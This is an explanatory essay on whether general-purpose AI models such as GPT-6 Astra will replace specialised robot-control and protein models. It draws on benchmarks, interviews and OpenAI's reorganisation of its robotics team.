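# Will general-purpose AI models absorb specialised models for robotics and biology?

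## General-purpose models, specialised models and what absorption would mean

Much of the recent progress of AI in robotics and biology has come from specialised models, each trained for one field. One turns camera images into the movements of a robot arm, and another estimates how likely a change in a protein is to stop it working. General-purpose models, which companies train mainly on text, code and images for use in any field, did neither job well until recently. Since September 2026 they have begun to do parts of both, and researchers, companies and investors disagree about whether specialised models will last.

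Most of the models on either side of the dispute are foundation models, a term researchers introduced in 2021 for large models that learn from broad data and that others can then adapt to many tasks. Developers first pretrain the model by hiding part of each example, having the model predict the missing part, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error, across millions of examples. Nobody has to label the data by hand, which matters a lot in biology because there are hundreds of millions of raw sequences, while confirmed labels, such as a finding that a given variant causes disease, are scarce and take much labour to produce (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Biologists*). A model takes in and produces data in units called tokens. These are words or pieces of words for a text model and single amino acids for a protein model, so a protein of 300 amino acids is 300 tokens.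 Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Researchers call a model's performance zero-shot when it does a job with no examples of it and no training on it.

The present argument centres on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work as the areas where the model leads, but does not list robot control.

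### Three kinds of specialised model

Some specialised models are trained without any ordinary text. Researchers at Meta trained the protein language model ESM2 from scratch on UniRef, a public collection of protein sequences, and its vocabulary is the 20 standard amino acids. Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2 learned in a similar way from the genomes of many species. The kind of data such a model takes as input strictly limits what it can do. ESM2 can score a mutation in a protein that was absent from its training data, but it cannot score a change to a single letter of DNA, because it has no tokens for DNA. It also cannot take a biologist's question in English. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of protein structure prediction models in *Calpha*. They say that each model maps a fixed kind of input to a fixed kind of output, and that none takes instructions in natural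 language or explains its answer.

Most of the large robot models started as language models that could also process images. In 2023 researchers at Google trained one such model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it took in a text instruction and a camera image and put out the position and rotation of a gripper. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the result, RT-2, as the first vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA is one type of robot policy, the part of a system that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. In the simplest VLAs, the further training gives new meanings to output tokens that used to stand for pieces of English. One of these models, OpenVLA, produces seven tokens at each step: three for the direction of movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026, *Are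 Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*).

Some biology models are also built from general-purpose ones. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4b micro by further training a scaled-down GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI found that the model's output kept improving with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, an unprecedented length for a protein model. The company's current life-sciences model is GPT-Rosalind. Its summer update combined the coding and tool use of the general-purpose GPT-5.5 with greater ability in medicinal chemistry and genomics (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*).

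The smallest specialised models do a single job. In robotics, a group records people carrying out a task with the robot, then trains a compact network to turn camera images into movements. Stulp and colleagues credit much of the recent success of this approach to diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a movement and need far less data than earlier methods of learning from demonstration. A policy for one task is not strictly a foundation model, but it is an alternative to one for controlling the robot. ChromBPNet is a rough counterpart in biology. It predicts one laboratory measurement, how accessible a stretch of DNA is, from about two thousand letters of sequence.

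When a general-purpose model receives extra training for a specialised task, it is hard to say which kind of model is winning. RT-2, for example, was developed from a language model and is used to control robots. Suppose a robot maker replaces a policy trained only on robot data with a vision-language-action (VLA) model built on a general-purpose model. One observer will describe the switch as a general-purpose model taking over, and another as a better specialised model winning.

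A general-purpose model absorbs a specialised skill if it learns the skill and keeps its breadth, but it becomes a specialised model if the extra training removes most of that breadth. Stulp and colleagues report that fine-tuning on robot movements can weaken a model's ability to follow language. In the Calpha project, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open chat model, to output protein structures, and its accuracy on 350 questions from a general-knowledge test fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. That loss of seven points places Calpha somewhere between absorption and specialisation.

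OpenAI made the case for both specialised and general-purpose models in autumn 2026. An update of 11 September to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) calls GPT-Rosalind "our specialized model for life sciences research" and announces published prices from 5 October. On 30 October, OpenAI released a new version with its own safety document, *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Less than four weeks later, the company released a preprint on protein design by its GPT-6 models with the subtitle "Beyond Specialized Models". The difference between the two product lines may be modest. On LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, the first GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, told R&D World that using GPT-Rosalind instead of the default model with the same research plug-ins brings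 deeper domain knowledge. OpenAI also limits GPT-Rosalind to vetted organisations as a safeguard against biological misuse. A specialised model could therefore remain in use after losing its technical advantage, because access to it is easier to restrict.

### Four things "absorption" can mean

Absorption means that a general-purpose model becomes able to do a specialised model's work, so nobody needs the separate model. People who predict or deny absorption often mean different things by it. The table applies four of these meanings to two tasks: placing a cup on a shelf, and judging whether a mutation (here, the swap of one amino acid for another) harms a protein.

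| Sense | Placing a cup on a shelf | Judging a mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The general-purpose model takes in camera images and outputs the points to which the gripper should move; ordinary control software works out the joint angles. | The general-purpose model takes in the sequence and the change, reasons in text or code, and gives a verdict. |
| Trained-in | The developer adds robot demonstrations to the model's training, and the model that drafts letters now also outputs movements. | The developer adds protein sequences and measured effects of mutations to the training, and the same model scores the change. |
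| Tool call | The general-purpose model breaks "tidy the kitchen" into steps and passes "cup onto shelf" to a robot policy. | The general-purpose model sends the sequence to ESM2, gets back a score and explains it to the user. |
| Commercial | A robot maker stops paying for a separate robot model. | A drug company drops its specialised software and keeps one general subscription. |

Unaided absorption is the strongest claim and the easiest to test, because a tester can remove the specialised model and see what the general-purpose model can do alone. For robots, it means direct control, in which the general-purpose model chooses the movement targets itself. According to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese account of the first fifty days after Astra's release, the model put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts in September tests but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only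 2. Placing a cup on a shelf would probably be harder than the block task, because a cup has to land upright, and easier than the puzzle, because a shelf, unlike a puzzle slot, allows an error of a centimetre.

How well a language model judges mutations without help from a specialised model depends heavily on how the question is asked. Cai and colleagues discuss BioReason, a 2025 system that joins a language model to a DNA model. The language model alone named the disease a variant causes with 90% accuracy when it was given a written description of the gene and pathway. When it was given only the DNA sequence and asked whether the variant was harmful, its accuracy was 49%, about what guessing would achieve if the two answers were equally common. That language model is older than the GPT-6 family, and the newer models do better on at least one related task. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*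 (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's preprint, reports a score of 0.57 for GPT-6.2 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, against 0.41 for GPT-5.6. Stability is only part of what determines whether a mutation is harmful, since a mutation can ruin the site where a protein does its work and still leave the protein stable.

A fair test of trained-in absorption is whether the specialised model still has to run when somebody asks a question. By that test, Calpha and BioReason combine general and specialised models without either kind absorbing the other. Calpha brings protein data into a chat model, and Liu and colleagues want abilities that now belong to separate biomolecular models to become part of a general one. But Calpha still runs ESM2 to supply information about each amino acid, and a pretrained structure model called SimpleFold to produce the coordinates. BioReason's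 score on harmful variants rose from 49% to 80% when its language model received Evo 2's numerical summary of the DNA, but only to 61% with Nucleotide Transformer in Evo 2's place, so much of its performance depended on the specialised component. Cai and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which a biology model grades the language model's answers during fine-tuning. The biology model can be switched off afterwards, though the language model keeps the errors it learned from it.

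Tool calls fail the same test and can hardly be called absorption. They are on the list because the user sees one conversation and one answer, with no sign of the other model. In Google's SayCan, from 2022, a language model chose steps such as "obtain a rag" and other software moved the robot. Two models can also share the choice of movements. When Astra checked a VLA's candidate movements before the robot made them, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining, 虎嗅网 reports. Both models contributed to that result.

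A correct answer doesn't always show which model produced it. Cai and colleagues describe an AI agent, with access to the specialised DNA model AlphaGenome, that had to find the gene behind a variant linked to cholesterol. The agent correctly named SORT1 and cited AlphaGenome's score in support, but AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. It would therefore be wrong to count the answer as a success for AlphaGenome, or for the agent and AlphaGenome together.

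Commercial absorption could happen before the technical question is settled, if buyers decide that a slightly worse answer from a model they already pay for is good enough. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the protein preprint, makes the buyer's case that if a general-purpose model can take over protein design, a company needs only one GPT-6 subscription and can stop paying for specialised tools. Spending could also understate the use of specialised models. The weights of ESM2 are public, so a laboratory may depend on a specialised model every day without paying anyone for it. In robotics, investors have begun to price in the risk that general-purpose models will replace the companies that make robot models, but factory lines still run as they did before.

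### Why the question became pressing in September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its demonstrations of three-dimensional modelling, including a car transmission, led people to wonder whether it could control a robot. The following week, an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, posted a video of Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions for a separate robot model to carry out, but Astra specified the gripper's positions itself. It briefly topped a public robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robot control, although Williams notes that it stops for seconds at a time between movements.

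On 24 November, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which presented new proteins that the models had designed by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, 35 of 322 small proteins attached to their intended targets. 凤凰网 points out that specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for these designs and screened the candidates. The GPT-6 models therefore invented the protein shapes unaided but relied on other models after that.

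There are three views on whether general-purpose models will absorb specialised ones. The takeover view is that general-purpose models will become good enough to do the specialised work themselves. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model with both strong reasoning and strong control of movement is "totally possible". The persistence view is that specialised models will last because the work demands speed, low cost and data that general-purpose models lack. Wang Qian, who founded the robot company X Square Robot, argued this at a Shanghai conference, which *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) covered a week after Astra's release. Han Zheng, another robotics founder, put forward the division-of-labour view at the same conference. On this view, general-purpose models will interpret the scene and plan, and would permanently call specialised models as tools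 to grasp, move and insert.

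## The case that general-purpose models will take over

People who expect a takeover usually start by arguing that skill in one field is mostly made up of abilities that other fields also need. Chen Tianxing, a researcher on RoboDojo, the robot-control benchmark that Astra briefly led, makes this argument in 易's *具身公司的桌子要被掀翻了* (2026), a set of interviews with people in Chinese robotics. Chen says that controlling a robot requires perceiving three-dimensional space and understanding how things interact. He says language models already have some general intelligence, so he isn't surprised that they can combine these abilities to control a robot once they understand space well enough.

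The ability to correct errors probably belongs on the same list. 虎嗅网 reports that when Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model reviewed camera images of each version and adjusted the force and position of its next strokes. A model does something similar when it runs its own code, finds a fault and rewrites it. Li Zhongyu, who studies robot control at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 about more than 200 tasks on a real two-armed robot, in which a general-purpose model raised its success rate by learning from its own attempts, without being retrained. Li is a useful source on this point because he does not expect general-purpose models to fully replace robot models in the short term.

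If the argument is right, robot control should improve as general-purpose models improve, even when nobody is trying to improve it. There was some support for this in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled Astra's success rate on RoboDojo two months after Astra came out. But part of the gain may have come from work on robotics, because 易 says only that some of the tasks in Anthropic's demonstration video involved no special training.

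### Computation and money

The takeover view also draws on the history of AI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around the understanding of strong players. In speech recognition and computer vision, learning from data displaced rules written by experts. Sutton attributed this pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper. He argued that built-in knowledge helps at first, but methods that can use more computation keep improving and eventually do better.

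Chen similarly says that robotics has to respect scaling, the tendency of models to improve with more data and computation. He adds that vision-language-action models (VLAs) have not yet shown strong performance on unfamiliar tasks without task-specific training, despite all the robot data used to train them.

Sutton's essay does not settle the matter, though, because he was comparing learning and search with hand-written knowledge. Specialised models can fit his "bitter lesson" too. The protein language model ESM2 learned from raw data with very little hand-written biology, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with a separately trained network for each game. The lesson favours large-scale learning, whether by one model or several. Using it to predict a takeover requires the further premise that computation used for broad training also improves performance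 in narrow fields. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself questioned whether language models are an example of his lesson, because they take in so much human knowledge through text.

Another argument is that companies building general-purpose models can far outspend robotics companies and have more computing power and staff. Robotics companies do have money. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) mentions a funding round of up to $1.4 billion for the robot maker NEURA, and a plan by Figure, which makes humanoid robots, to train its models on as many as 100,000 GPUs. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $10.9 billion, nearly eight times the NEURA round.

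OpenAI also favours language models when it allocates resources. Researchers there apply to senior executives for computing credits. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* cites people close to the company who say that researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) adds that the company wound down several projects outside language.

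Larger budgets could therefore let general-purpose models take over even if broad training were the less efficient way to get a good robot model. Their lead could also grow, because investors who expect specialised models to lose will put less money into them, and those models will then fall further behind. Either approach might win with equal funding, but customers have no particular reason to consider that when choosing between the models on sale.

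Chen doubts that the slowness of today's general-purpose models will protect specialised ones. He expects developers to distil the large models, which means training smaller and cheaper ones to imitate them, and to add more robot data to their training. He thinks these steps together could bring at least moderate speed. He predicts that robotics will become one of many businesses for the general-purpose companies, much as games might. But he does not expect a total takeover, because VLAs may remain more efficient for tasks with little variety, and a company with 10,000 robots already at work would be hard to displace quickly, even for a rival with a more intelligent model.

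Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, has said that his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough, and that GPT-7 might solve robot control outright, according to 虎嗅网. Unitree's strength is in robot hardware, so it stands to gain if someone else supplies a capable model.

### The record in fields that work with text

Researchers have already compared general-purpose models with specialised ones in finance, medicine and science question-answering. The best-known early case is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained in 2023. It had 50 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and about half of its training text was financial. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, beat it on several financial tasks, including questions that require arithmetic on company reports.

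On medical exam questions, the lead passed back and forth between specialised and general-purpose models. At the end of 2022, Google's Med-PaLM, a general-purpose language model adapted to medicine, scored about 67% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 overtook it in early 2023, and Med-PaLM 2 then went ahead with 86.5%. In November 2023, researchers at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% by changing only the prompts, with no medical fine-tuning.

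Recent comparisons mostly favour general-purpose models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 general-purpose models and four science-specialised ones on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science, based on published papers and laboratory data. Each question comes with evidence such as a spectrum, a microscope image or a gel, and the team removed or revised any question that a model could answer from the text alone. The general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the specialised ones averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with 54.9%, followed by Astra with 53.7%.

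Few science models can process images, so all four specialised models, including Intern-S1-Pro, come from one family. The gap could therefore reflect how one developer trains its models. One of the four, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, better than several of the general-purpose models. Han and colleagues say that the comparison cannot separate the effect of specialisation from differences in scale and training. They work at Alibaba, whose general-purpose Qwen models were among the 24. On the other hand, they marked refusals as wrong answers, which lowered the scores of Anthropic's general-purpose models on some biology questions.

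The models were more unevenly matched in *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), which compared four science models with three general-purpose ones on truthfulness, resistance to misleading inputs, safety and research ethics. The general-purpose models did better overall in all four areas. But two of the science models had only 6 and 7 billion parameters, and a third, Galactica, dates from 2022. The fourth, FORGE-L, was trained on 257 billion tokens of scientific articles, whereas Meta's general-purpose Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many. The study is good evidence that a scientist in 2025 should have preferred the general-purpose models, but it provides very little evidence about how specialised training affects a model.

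*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that. It tested language models on 204 text-only questions from the US astronomy olympiad, and GPT-5 marked each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). Two of the models were the same size, one specialised and one not.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Mean score |
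|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | Undisclosed | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General-purpose | 120 billion | 0.65 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 70 billion | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General-purpose | 20 billion | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General-purpose | 70 billion | 0.26 |

AstroSage beat the Llama model of its own size by seven points, the equivalent of 15 more fully correct answers, so training on astronomy probably helped. But GPT-OSS 20B, a newer general-purpose model less than a third as large, scored about the same as AstroSage. When Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the answers instead, GPT-OSS 20B scored clearly higher, at 0.49 against AstroSage's 0.36. General progress between model generations raised scores here at least as much as specialising did. The benefit of specialising was also hard to find in smaller models, where AstroSage 8B scored 0.10 and the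 general-purpose Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.12.

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) controlled more carefully for the starting point by comparing models fine-tuned on scientific data with the models they were built from. They asked each model to write a 200-word paragraph, followed by references, on each of 2,500 scientific concepts. Taken together, the fine-tuned models made fewer claims that the literature supported, cited fewer real publications and used more confident language than the original models.

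The results on factual support are more mixed for individual pairs. SciTulu-70B scored 0.655 on one measure, almost the same as the 0.656 of its parent, Tulu-2-70B. But it scored only 0.18 on valid citations, compared with 0.30 for its parent, and citations generally got worse across the pairs. The fine-tuned models were mostly small or based on models from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for a specialised version of a current frontier model. It does show that further training on a field's own literature can make a model worse at citing valid sources, a skill that scientists need.

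In medicine, the parties to this dispute have a stake in its outcome. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study published in June by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models did better on 500 questions from two standard benchmarks, with three AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models had trained on the answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians ranked the responses without knowing which model had written each one. The general-purpose models also ranked higher on these questions.

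OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its model to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

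The physicians' blind ranking is the best evidence in the dispute because benchmark contamination does not affect it. Even so, Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that an overall ranking favours general-purpose models because they write more fluently. She also says that general models "often outperform smaller bespoke models" once they can take in a specialty's text, images or data. However, OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its specialised product, and one paediatrician told Spichak that he gets better answers from it than from frontier models, partly because it is laid out for clinicians and gives references.

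### From text to motion and molecules

This record is mixed evidence for a forecast about robots and proteins. The specialised models were often smaller or older than their rivals, so the comparisons do not show that specialised training is useless. But the budget argument predicts that specialised models will be smaller and older, because each new general-purpose model makes the previous generation of specialised ones look dated. A developer can reduce this disadvantage by building on a recent general-purpose model, but then depends on another company's model or on a large budget of its own.

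The more serious weakness is that finance, medicine and astronomy are fields that people write about. A general-purpose model is already trained on textbooks, exam solutions and research papers in all three, so specialised training mostly adds more of the same material. But nobody writes down how hard they grip a wet glass. Papers describe what proteins do, but a protein language model learns patterns in millions of sequences that mean nothing to a human reader. General-purpose models may therefore have outperformed specialised ones in text because their training already covered the field, and that advantage would not extend to motion or molecules.

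Chen's argument is one answer to this objection, since a model that could work out a movement from its understanding of space would not need to have learned it from examples. The science benchmark gives some reason to doubt this. When Han and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by cause, the largest share for a typical model, about a third, came from reading images imprecisely, for example when taking a value off a curve. Another fifth came from assuming what is usually true when the image showed something else. A robot controller with the same tendency would reach for where a cup normally stands. These errors were on scientific figures, and a robot has a chance to correct itself because it gets a new image after each movement. But they suggest that doing better on written knowledge does not guarantee precise perception.

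Developers of general-purpose models can also answer the objection by adding the missing data. Protein sequences are public, and anyone with enough money can pay people to operate robots and record the movements. The case for a takeover then depends less on what Astra can already do unaided and more on whether one model can learn all these fields together without getting worse at any of them.

### OpenAI moves its robotics researchers

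OpenAI's reorganisation of its robotics work in November 2026 fits the view that general-purpose models will take over. Shao reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) that the company no longer has a separate robotics team. The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff moved to the larger Applied organisation, which reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

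OpenAI had left robotics once before, when it wound down its first team in 2020. Its cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later said that robot data was limited and that other routes to human-like AI were more efficient. The company began building a new team in 2024. By January 2026, about 100 people were working in three shifts to collect robot data at a laboratory in San Francisco, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). In September, OpenAI was still offering base salaries of up to $500,000 for some robotics jobs.

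OpenAI says the reason is that it changed its technical approach. At the start of the year, it told Shao, its researchers assumed that the best way forward was to build on models such as Sora, its video generator, reasoning that a model that makes realistic video must have some implicit grasp of physics. According to 宋, they planned to distil what the video model had learned into a robot policy. Then Astra and other general-purpose models turned out to work on robots directly, so the company skipped that step. Guanya Shi, who teaches robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, reads the move as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem" and sees it as one more application of general intelligence, like coding tools or software for lawyers.

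OpenAI denies that disbanding its robotics team means it is giving up on robots. Its spokesperson said the reorganisation was meant to speed the work up, and the company still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, replied to the news on X that robotics research continues and that the company has 15 open positions in it. 钟 notes that OpenAI was advertising more than 800 positions in all. Schnurr did not answer when another user asked whether OpenAI really meant Astra to handle physical control directly.

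Financial pressure may also explain the decision. OpenAI is seeking new funding and preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff last year to give up "side quests". The company has since dropped Sora, the model its robotics plan had relied on. 宋 thinks technical progress and financial pressure may both have driven the decision, which seems the most plausible explanation. Cost-cutting alone would not explain why OpenAI kept the researchers, the hardware work and the open positions, but a company short of money had good reason to welcome evidence that one model could do both jobs.

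OpenAI may still need robot data after the reorganisation. Wang Hao, a cofounder of X Square Robot, told 易 that OpenAI buys such data, which he takes as a sign that Astra lacks physical precision and can barely model forces and motion. Wang's company sells a rival approach, so he has a commercial interest in criticising Astra. If he is right about the purchases, OpenAI is probably working towards trained-in absorption, which means training the general-purpose model itself on robot data.

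## The case that specialised models will last

Wang Hao doubts that OpenAI can get a good robot model by buying data. In his interview with 易, he describes a "quick victory" camp, led by the big general-purpose companies, which expects to solve robot control by buying enough robot data and adding it to a model's training. He places X Square Robot in a camp preparing for a long war, because he does not believe one large investment will solve the problem.

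Forecasts that specialised models will last can refer to models or to products. A separate model has its own weights, while a separate product is sold for one kind of work and can run on weights that a general-purpose AI company trained. A warehouse robot that sends its camera images to Astra and acts on the replies is a separate product without a separate model. If the robot's maker distils Astra into a small model and installs it in the robot, that model has its own weights, but the maker still depends on OpenAI for the abilities copied from Astra. The case that specialised products will last is much stronger than the case for specialised models developed without a general-purpose one.

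### Physical data that nobody has recorded

Wang thinks language models cope with unfamiliar requests largely because they learned from a broad range of text. Most of what happens in the physical world goes unrecorded, so a robot model learns from a small, fairly closed set of situations and then has to act in many situations outside it. Some of the missing information, such as force and touch, does not show up on camera and is hard to put into words, so someone has to collect it deliberately.

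Wang does not think money alone will close the gap. He says even ten million hours of recordings may not produce a good model if the people making them do not understand models, or if training results do not guide what they record next.

A company that builds general-purpose models can meet that condition by collecting the data itself. OpenAI began building its robot-data laboratory in February 2025, had more than quadrupled its size by January 2026, and was by then planning a second one, 凤凰网科技 reports. Such companies can also buy data from outside suppliers. Ding Zhezhang, who cofounded a robot-data company, told 易 that suppliers used to work out for themselves which data helped, but can now follow the technical choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google. Ding would profit from their orders, but buyers do have good reason to specify the data they need. Using the data is a harder problem.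 Li Zhongyu, the robot-control researcher in Hong Kong, found that simply adding robot data to a general-purpose model's training did not always improve its robot control and could damage its reasoning.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, disputes how much physical data a robot model needs. In Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), a podcast interview from before Astra's release, he says that developers should start from a model that has already learned common sense about the world from internet video. The robot data then only has to teach the model to connect that knowledge to one extra output, the robot's actions. He expects that Google's video generator Veo 3 would make a fairly good video of his robot doing a dexterous task from a photograph of the robot and a written request. But a video shows where a hand goes and not how hard it presses, so Tedrake's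 approach would need the most robot data for the forces that worry Wang.

Physical Intelligence builds its robot models on models pretrained on web data, while Generalist builds its own from scratch, according to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*. Tedrake favours building on a pretrained model: "I would not throw away the base model." Generalist's approach is the most direct test of the case for separate models. If a robot model built from scratch beat every adapted one, general-purpose training would turn out to add little to robot control.

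Wang himself does not expect robot models to stay separate permanently. He believes that general intelligence will eventually take only one form, and doubts that today's language-model companies will necessarily reach it first. Those companies are extending digital intelligence into the physical world, while his company is building a general model around physical constraints. If he is right, separate robot models will last until someone reaches general intelligence, and a model descended from one of them might then absorb the language models.

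### Force, motion and molecules as text

Another argument is that sensor readings and motor commands are hard to process as text quickly enough. A person who feels a plate slipping tightens their grip within a fraction of a second. A model working in text would have to read the pressure data and write out new force values as tokens before the plate fell. Astra cannot yet work at that pace. When it drove the legs of a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the run lasted only five seconds because the model could not reason fast enough, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra does not react well enough to sudden changes around it. He added that it is far too large to run on board a robot, which would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection fails.

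Li suspects that general-purpose models also lack a sense of passing time. In his example, a robot has to take a key from its left and hang it on a rack to its right. A person would pick up the key with the left hand and pass it to the right. The model tended to do the whole job with one arm and hold the other where its wrist camera had a better view. Li takes this as a sign of strong spatial understanding, because the model could predict how moving an arm would change the camera's view. But this was often slower, and he thinks the model's training gave too little weight to time.

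In biology, the difficulty for general-purpose models is geometry. A protein structure file gives three coordinates for each atom. Rotating the protein changes nearly every number in the file but not the molecule itself, so a model that takes in the numbers as text has to learn that the two files are equivalent. DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2, its 2020 protein structure model, so that rotating the molecule made no difference to the calculation. Calpha, the chat model that outputs protein structures, uses a specialised component for the coordinates.

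These are good reasons for new kinds of input and output, but a developer can add those to a general-purpose model. Language models once took in only text, and developers added images without splitting off a separate line of models. Tedrake's extra output for robot actions would be a similar addition. The special geometry may not be essential either, because DeepMind dropped it from the part of AlphaFold 3 that generates coordinates and instead trained that part on randomly rotated copies of each molecule. A model can also write a program that computes coordinates instead of writing them token by token, as OpenAI's GPT-6 models did when they designed new protein shapes.

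Speed is harder to add, because a very large model takes longer to produce each output, whatever its form. Shen's point about lost connections is the strongest part of this case. A robot that has to keep working without a connection needs a second set of weights on board, though OpenAI could supply them by distilling Astra.

### Mason's map of tasks

The roboticist Matthew Mason argued for specialists in a debate at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. The moderators defined generalists as robots that can do everything humans can, and specialists as robots that do specific tasks reliably and fast. Mason's *Should robots be generalists or specialists?* (2026) sets out his three-minute case. He asks his audience to picture the universe of all tasks a person might ask a robot to do. A welding robot covers a small region of it, and a robot equal to a human would cover a large one.

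Animals also have regions on the map. The octopus's region overlaps with the human one, but neither contains the other, because each species can do things the other cannot. Making every robot a generalist would mean deleting all the small regions, which Mason thinks is as silly as wanting all animals to be human. He also compares it to putting humanity back at the centre of the universe after Copernicus. He concludes that some robots should be generalists, and that the right mix depends on the application. In a kitchen, the cook is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are specialists.

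The dishwasher and octopus examples support different arguments. People can do almost all of a dishwasher's job by hand, and they buy the machine because it saves them time, so that example is about efficiency. The octopus example is about what is possible at all, because an octopus can squeeze through a gap that would stop any human, however skilled. That argument seems right for robot bodies. An arm strong enough to lift an engine is too bulky to work inside a blood vessel, however good its software is.

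Models do not exclude each other in this way. If model A can do the tasks in R(A) and model B can do those in R(B), a developer can put both into one system with a switch that sends each request to the right model. The system then covers R(A) ∪ R(B). A roboticist cannot do the same with an engine hoist and a surgical catheter. Somebody defending Mason could fairly reply that two models with a switch are still two models. Whether one set of weights can cover both sets of tasks without losing skill in either depends on how well joint training works, which a map of tasks does not show.

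Mason's picture fits models better if each task includes its limits. "Place the cup" and "place the cup within two seconds, using only the computer inside the robot" are then different tasks, and a very large model may manage only the first. The system that switches between two models does not help, because it needs enough memory for both. Mason's argument then becomes one about speed and cost.

The number of different robots also does not determine the number of different models. One general-purpose model could run both welding arms and warehouse trolleys, and one humanoid could use a dozen small policies for separate jobs. Mason defends separate products in the sense of separate machines, so he could be right that specialised robots will always be useful even if specialised models disappear.

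### The cost of breadth

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for limited tasks. Training a new model for every service would now be wasteful, because adapting a foundation model costs a small fraction as much.

The main economic reason left for specialising is the cost of running the model. A general-purpose model has a network large enough for law, programming and chemistry, even when the request is to pick up a box. Many large models reduce computation by running only part of the network for each token, but the whole model still has to be held in memory. A developer who has adapted a model to one task will therefore want to shrink it as far as the task allows. A model that sorts parcels can probably be shrunk a lot, but one that plans a research programme can be shrunk much less because it may need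 almost any kind of knowledge.

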